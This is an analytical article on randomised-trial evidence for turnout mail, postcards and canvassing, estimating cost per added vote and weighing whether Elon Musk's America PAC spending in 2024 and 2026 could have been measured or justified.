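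Experimenters can measure turnout much more reliably than persuasion, because the voter file records who voted. They randomly split a list of voters, send mail to one part and later compare turnout in the two parts. Most of the recent published tests come from non-Republican groups, so applying their results to America PAC assumes that occasional Republican voters respond similarly.

Vote Forward's *2024 General Election* reports on a turnout mail programme in which volunteers sent nearly 10 million letters in 28 states, with 53 randomised trials built in. The letters raised turnout by 0.16 percentage points among people who seldom vote. They had almost no effect on turnout among "surge" voters, who had skipped 2016 but voted in at least one major election since. Nearly 76 percent of that group voted in 2024, which left little room for the letters to raise turnout further.

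Vote Forward estimates the total gain at about 9,000 votes. An increase of 0.16 points among the 3.9 million infrequent voters on its lists would produce only about 6,200, so the larger figure is probably based on a less conservative estimate. The group says the effect is close to the average for turnout programmes tested in presidential years.

Postcards have performed about as well. Progressive Turnout Project's *Optimizing Two Waves of People Powered Postcards* (2023) found that one card raised turnout in the 2020 general election by 0.2 points and that two cards raised it by the same amount. The group suspected that the second card didn't help because it arrived too soon after the first with the same message, a risk for any campaign that starts in mid-August and mails the same households repeatedly.

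Door-knocking was central to Musk's plan. FLIP NC, a group that canvasses for Democrats in North Carolina, found a modest rise in turnout in its *2024 Voter Outreach Analysis*, but the rise was within the margin of error. The effect had been much larger in 2018, and the group expected a larger one again in 2026 because fewer people vote in midterms, leaving canvassers more non-voters to reach.

These results partly support the Musk team's preference for turnout over persuasion. Converting an opponent changes the margin twice as much as turning out a supporter, but if persuasion really has no effect on average, any increase in turnout is worth more. None of the tests shows that turnout mail should attack anyone. The letters and postcards that worked were handwritten by volunteers and very different from a printed mailer about Chris Pappas.

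### What an added vote costs

Suppose a group mails one leaflet to 200,000 households, each with one Republican who seldom votes, and pays 50 cents per leaflet for printing and postage. The price is an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The mailing costs $100,000. If it raises turnout by 0.16 points, as the 2024 letters did, it adds 320 votes at about $313 each. In general:

cost per added vote = price per household ÷ turnout effect = $0.50 ÷ 0.0016 ≈ $313

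The cost depends only on the price and the effect, because the size of the list cancels out. The table uses the same list and price with other effects. The last row is for a hypothetical midterm in which mail works about three times as well as it did in 2024.

| Turnout effect used | Size of effect | Added votes | Cost per added vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote Forward, seldom-voters, 2024 | 0.16 points | 320 | $313 |
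| Progressive Turnout Project, one card, 2020 | 0.2 points | 400 | $250 |
| Progressive Turnout Project, two cards, 2020 | 0.2 points | 400 | $500 |
| Hypothetical midterm effect | 0.5 points | 1,000 | $100 |

The uncertainty is much wider than the table suggests. Vote Forward calls its 0.16-point effect statistically significant, which by the usual standard means that the margin of error is smaller than the effect. The true effect could therefore be anything from just above zero to just under 0.32 points. A vote costs about $156 at the top of that range, and the cost rises without limit as the effect approaches zero.

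Some of the added voters will vote for the Democrat. If one in ten does, the 320 extra votes improve the Republican's margin by only 256, at about $390 per net vote.

At $313 a vote, all the mail in America PAC's first filing would have added about 2,600 votes across 15 House and Senate races. The number of voters limited the group more than money did. Dan Sullivan lost the Alaska Senate race by 12,458 votes. If a single mailing raised turnout by 0.16 percentage points, it would have had to reach almost 7.8 million people to close that gap, even if every added voter chose him, and only about 288,000 people voted in the race.

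### The case for spending anyway

Coppock, whose experiments found only small persuasive effects, said in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020) that these effects "could make the difference between winning and losing a close election." A donor as wealthy as Musk may also consider $313 per vote reasonable when control of the Senate is at stake.

In Ohio, one of the closest races, Brown led Jon Husted by 1.9 points when CNN projected the result. If an ad had cut Brown's support by the 0.7 points that Coppock and colleagues measured, and every lost vote had gone to Husted, the gap would have narrowed by 1.4 points. That assumes every Ohio voter saw the ad and its effect lasted until they voted. Most of the people America PAC aimed to reach did not intend to support Brown anyway.

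Defenders can also argue that an average effect is weak evidence about a well-chosen list. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) describes how Working America, a canvassing organisation, ran experiments early in a campaign to learn which voters were persuadable, then sent canvassers to similar people. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing targets from polls and experience. Vote Forward's results suggest that the choice of list matters for turnout too, since the same letters worked on one list and failed on another.

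Choosing the right ad can also help. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 experiments in which campaigns tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 respondents. They found small but meaningful differences in how persuasive the ads were, and common theories about persuasion did little to predict which ads would work. Testing is therefore useful, especially for campaigns that can afford to show the winning ad to a large audience.

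This is probably the best argument for America PAC's approach, since few groups have more money for testing. But it supports attacks only if testing showed that they worked better, and the group does not appear to have published any test results. Its late start also left little time for early experiments like Working America's.

### Measuring America PAC's own effect

America PAC could have measured its effect on turnout by leaving a random part of its list alone and comparing voting rates afterwards. The test would have to be large. For the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

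15.7 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share who would vote anyway and d is the effect, both as fractions. If half would vote anyway, detecting an effect of 0.16 points requires about 1.5 million people in each group, while detecting an effect of half a point requires about 157,000. The PAC says it knocked on more than 10 million doors in 2024, so it could have run even the larger test.

To learn whether attacks were the right choice, the group would have needed to send attack mail to some households, positive mail to others and nothing to the rest. Persuasion is harder to measure than turnout because ballots are secret, so researchers must use surveys or randomise whole precincts, as Coppock, Green and Porter did.

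The available evidence from 2024 falls well short of this. Grassroots Targeting's *Trump Campaign Best in Targeting for Turnout and Persuasion* (2025) reports that Trump turned out a larger share of his target voters than Kamala Harris did of hers, with the widest gaps among people who vote less often. The company sells targeting, and the comparison has no control group, so Trump's occasional voters may just have been more eager to vote that year.

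The AAPC Foundation (2025), linked to a trade association of political consultants, concluded from voter files that the "ground game matters." The files show differences in turnout and a fall in Democratic registration, but not how much of either was due to canvassing. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s ground game gamble pays off but comes with warning sign* quotes Charlie Kirk's claim that Trump would have lost Wisconsin without the work of Kirk's group, Turning Point Action. That claim has the same weakness. Several Republican groups were working the same states, so they could all claim the same votes.

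It isn't certain how much contact America PAC delivered. In September 2024, ABC News' *GOP in swing states say they see scant signs of groups door-knocking* reported that the group would not say how many canvassers it had. The owner of a Michigan canvassing firm had seen two of them in Oakland County, in an area where her data showed many infrequent voters. They were evidently in the right place, but seeing two canvassers is little evidence of the reach of a programme covering seven states.

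Commentators have mostly judged America PAC's 2026 spending by who won. *What the midterms told us about Elon Musk's political influence* (Cameron, 2026) ranks Musk's effort among the midterms' most conspicuous losses per dollar. That ranking doesn't measure the effect of the spending, because Republicans might have lost by more without it. Voter files will show which people on the group's lists voted in November, but comparing them with a random control group will be possible only if America PAC set one aside before it began.
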